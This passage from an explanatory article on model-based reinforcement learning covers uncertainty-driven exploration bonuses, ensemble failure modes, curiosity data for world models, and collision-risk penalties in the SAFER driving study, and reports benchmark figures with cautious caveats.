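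They also tested a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking place, using a model of the car's state instead of images. The optimistic agent learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. Without the bonus, the same system succeeded in only one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the other four.

### Using the same uncertainty as a bonus and a filter

One agent can use uncertainty in both ways. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains five small networks alongside DreamerV3. The networks' disagreement serves as an exploration bonus and also determines which imagined rollouts the policy may learn from.

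The bonus draws the policy towards uncertain states, and the filter could cancel this out by discarding rollouts that go there. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each predicted step's uncertainty with what is normal at that depth, since uncertainty rises along every rollout. They keep a running mean and standard deviation for each step and flag a state only if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The policy doesn't train on a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, so it can still learn from short excursions into unfamiliar states.

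After 100,000 steps in a simulated highway task, their agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Across six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. The bonus and the filter each helped alone, and they worked best together. However, the researchers chose control tasks and Atari games where DreamerV3 was known to struggle, so the average gain on other tasks is probably smaller. The agent also had a higher crash intensity on the highway (3,064 compared with DreamerV3's 2,449), perhaps partly because it drove further.

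In another AAAI paper, *Beyond Single-Speed Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues get the bonus from only two predictors. Their latent model has a fast branch that updates at every step and a slow branch that updates every few steps, and the bonus is the distance between the two branches' latent states. The full system averaged 612 across driving and control tasks, compared with 575 without the bonus and 460 with an ordinary single model. Most of the gain over the single model therefore came from other parts of the design.

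The two branches may disagree for reasons other than a lack of data. One updates less often, so it could lag behind fast motion even after unlimited training. The bonus fades over time by design, which limits how long such a permanent disagreement can attract the agent. But the bonus also fades for places the agent hasn't yet explored.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

If all members of an ensemble share an error, the ensemble can't protect a planner from it or direct exploration towards it. For example, if all five networks are wrong in the same way about pushes near the end of the crossbar, they disagree little there. The robot then gets almost no bonus for trying those pushes, even though that is where it most needs one.

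The opposite error is also possible if the networks are too small to represent how the block turns. Each may learn a different poor approximation, and they would then keep disagreeing however much data the robot collected. The robot would keep repeating pushes that turn the block, just as an agent can keep returning to a noisy television.

Ensembles also give the agent no bonus for some things it could find out during a trial. In the off-centre version of Push-T, a good model treats the position of the mass as uncertain until the block has moved. A small test push would show how the block turns, but all five networks can agree on the average outcome of the first push, so the agent gets no bonus for trying it. The ensemble measures uncertainty about the rules of the world, which stay the same from trial to trial, and not about the hidden state of the current trial.

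### Surprising but useless states

Even if an agent could estimate perfectly what its model can learn, it wouldn't know whether that knowledge is useful. Suppose a robot can make a push with a predicted reward of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 1, or scatter a heap of crumbs for no reward and an uncertainty of 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, SOMBRL's formula scores the push at 0.5 and the crumbs at 1, so the robot scatters the crumbs. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores are 0.41 and 0.1, so it makes the push. H-UCRL would choose the push in both cases, because no plausible arrangement of the crumbs brings a reward. SOMBRL's search is simpler, but its bonus counts uncertainty that can't affect the task. The proof gives the required $\lambda_n$, but in practice Sukhija and colleagues tune it automatically.

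The agent loses interest in the crumbs once its model has learned how they scatter, but a large world contains many other things that are learnable and useless. What counts as useless also depends on the agent's purpose. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot system called DySCOVER uses its world model's curiosity signal to collect images for training its vision. Almost any unfamiliar sight may help with that, and the paper evaluates the system mainly by how well its vision model reconstructs new images. A robot that has to deliver a block needs a narrower kind of experience.

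### Which new recordings help a planner?

Hansen and Wang compared several ways of collecting data for 10 tasks that were not in their model's pretraining data. They collected 50 trajectories per task with each method, trained the model further on them, and then planned with CEM. For the curiosity method, they reused one of their hallucination detectors, the round trip through the decoder and encoder. The agent used the model to simulate many 32-step action sequences, chose the one with the highest detector reading, executed 16 of its steps and planned again.

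| New data for the 10 tasks | Planning score | Rollout quality compared with a repeated frame (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | −12.5 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | +2.7 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | +3.0 |
| Expert policies | 0.362 | +2.8 |
| Human play | 0.362 | +3.9 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 | +4.0 |

Of the data collected without an expert or a person, only the curiosity data raised the planning score. This is encouraging, because the model that chose the actions was very poor at predicting these tasks. The model scored 0.276 without any new data. Curiosity data added 0.049 and expert data added 0.086, so curiosity brought a little over half the gain that expert data did. Hansen and Wang describe the score after curiosity as about 90% of the score after expert or human data, but that comparison includes the 0.276 the model had already scored.

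The scores are also imprecise because they come from only three episodes per task. If one of the 30 episodes changed from total failure to full success, the average would move by 0.033, nearly the 0.037 gap between curiosity and the experts. The 0.097 gap between curiosity and random actions is less likely to be due to chance, though it still could be with so few episodes. The model trained on the combined data scored highest, but it also had several times as many recordings as the others, so the amount of data, rather than the mixture, may explain its score.

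Training on data from curious exploration gave slightly better rollouts than training on expert data, but worse planning. Hansen and Wang explain that a world model needs broad data to predict well in general, whereas a planner mostly needs accurate predictions in the narrow range of situations that lead to success. Expert data covers those situations, while a curious agent visits them only if they happen to be unfamiliar.

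### When exploring means crashing

The unfamiliar situations that a driving model most needs to learn include collisions. A bonus for uncertainty would send the car towards them, which is acceptable only in a simulator. In *SAFER*, Qu and colleagues instead collected mistakes made by other drivers. They recorded 22 million steps in the CARLA driving simulator, including about 30,600 collisions. The drivers were an expert program and 13 half-trained ones. The researchers also added random noise to the controls and scripted errors such as braking too late, triggering these errors only when the expert could still have stopped in time.

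The expert labelled every recorded state with the action it would have taken and the return it expected from there. The world model could then learn what happens after a mistake, and the part that proposes actions could learn how to recover. Another network predicted the probability of a collision, and the planner subtracted a penalty proportional to that probability.

Drivers brake hard when a crash is near, so that network, trained on the recordings, may predict that braking makes a crash more likely. More recordings of the same kind would reinforce the error. Qu and colleagues therefore penalized the network in training whenever it rated a sequence of actions as more dangerous with extra braking than without.

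The system then trained for another million steps on its own driving, also in the simulator. The researchers tested each version on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences, so a perfect drive scores 1.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
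|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert's actions, no planning | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planning without a collision penalty | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planning with the penalty | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Penalty, and further training of the dynamics only | 0.719 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Penalty, and further training of the dynamics, reward and risk predictions | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, after retraining on a larger dataset with more pedestrians | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

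Planning alone did not improve on copying the expert. The planner completed more of each route but ran more red lights. The collision penalty and the full version of the further training each brought a clear gain. The gain from further training appeared only in the towns where the system had driven during that training, and the driving score didn't change in two towns that had supplied no data. The planner's own experience therefore improved its model only near the places where it had collected that experience.

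For the last version, the researchers looked for the model's weak points themselves instead of leaving the search to a bonus. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions they analysed involved a pedestrian, and the risk network missed these more often than collisions with vehicles. They added 6.5 million steps, including scenes with scripted pedestrians stepping into the car's path, and retrained the system. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third. The driving score rose by 0.033, which was within the margin of error, partly because the retrained system was more cautious and got stuck in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%.
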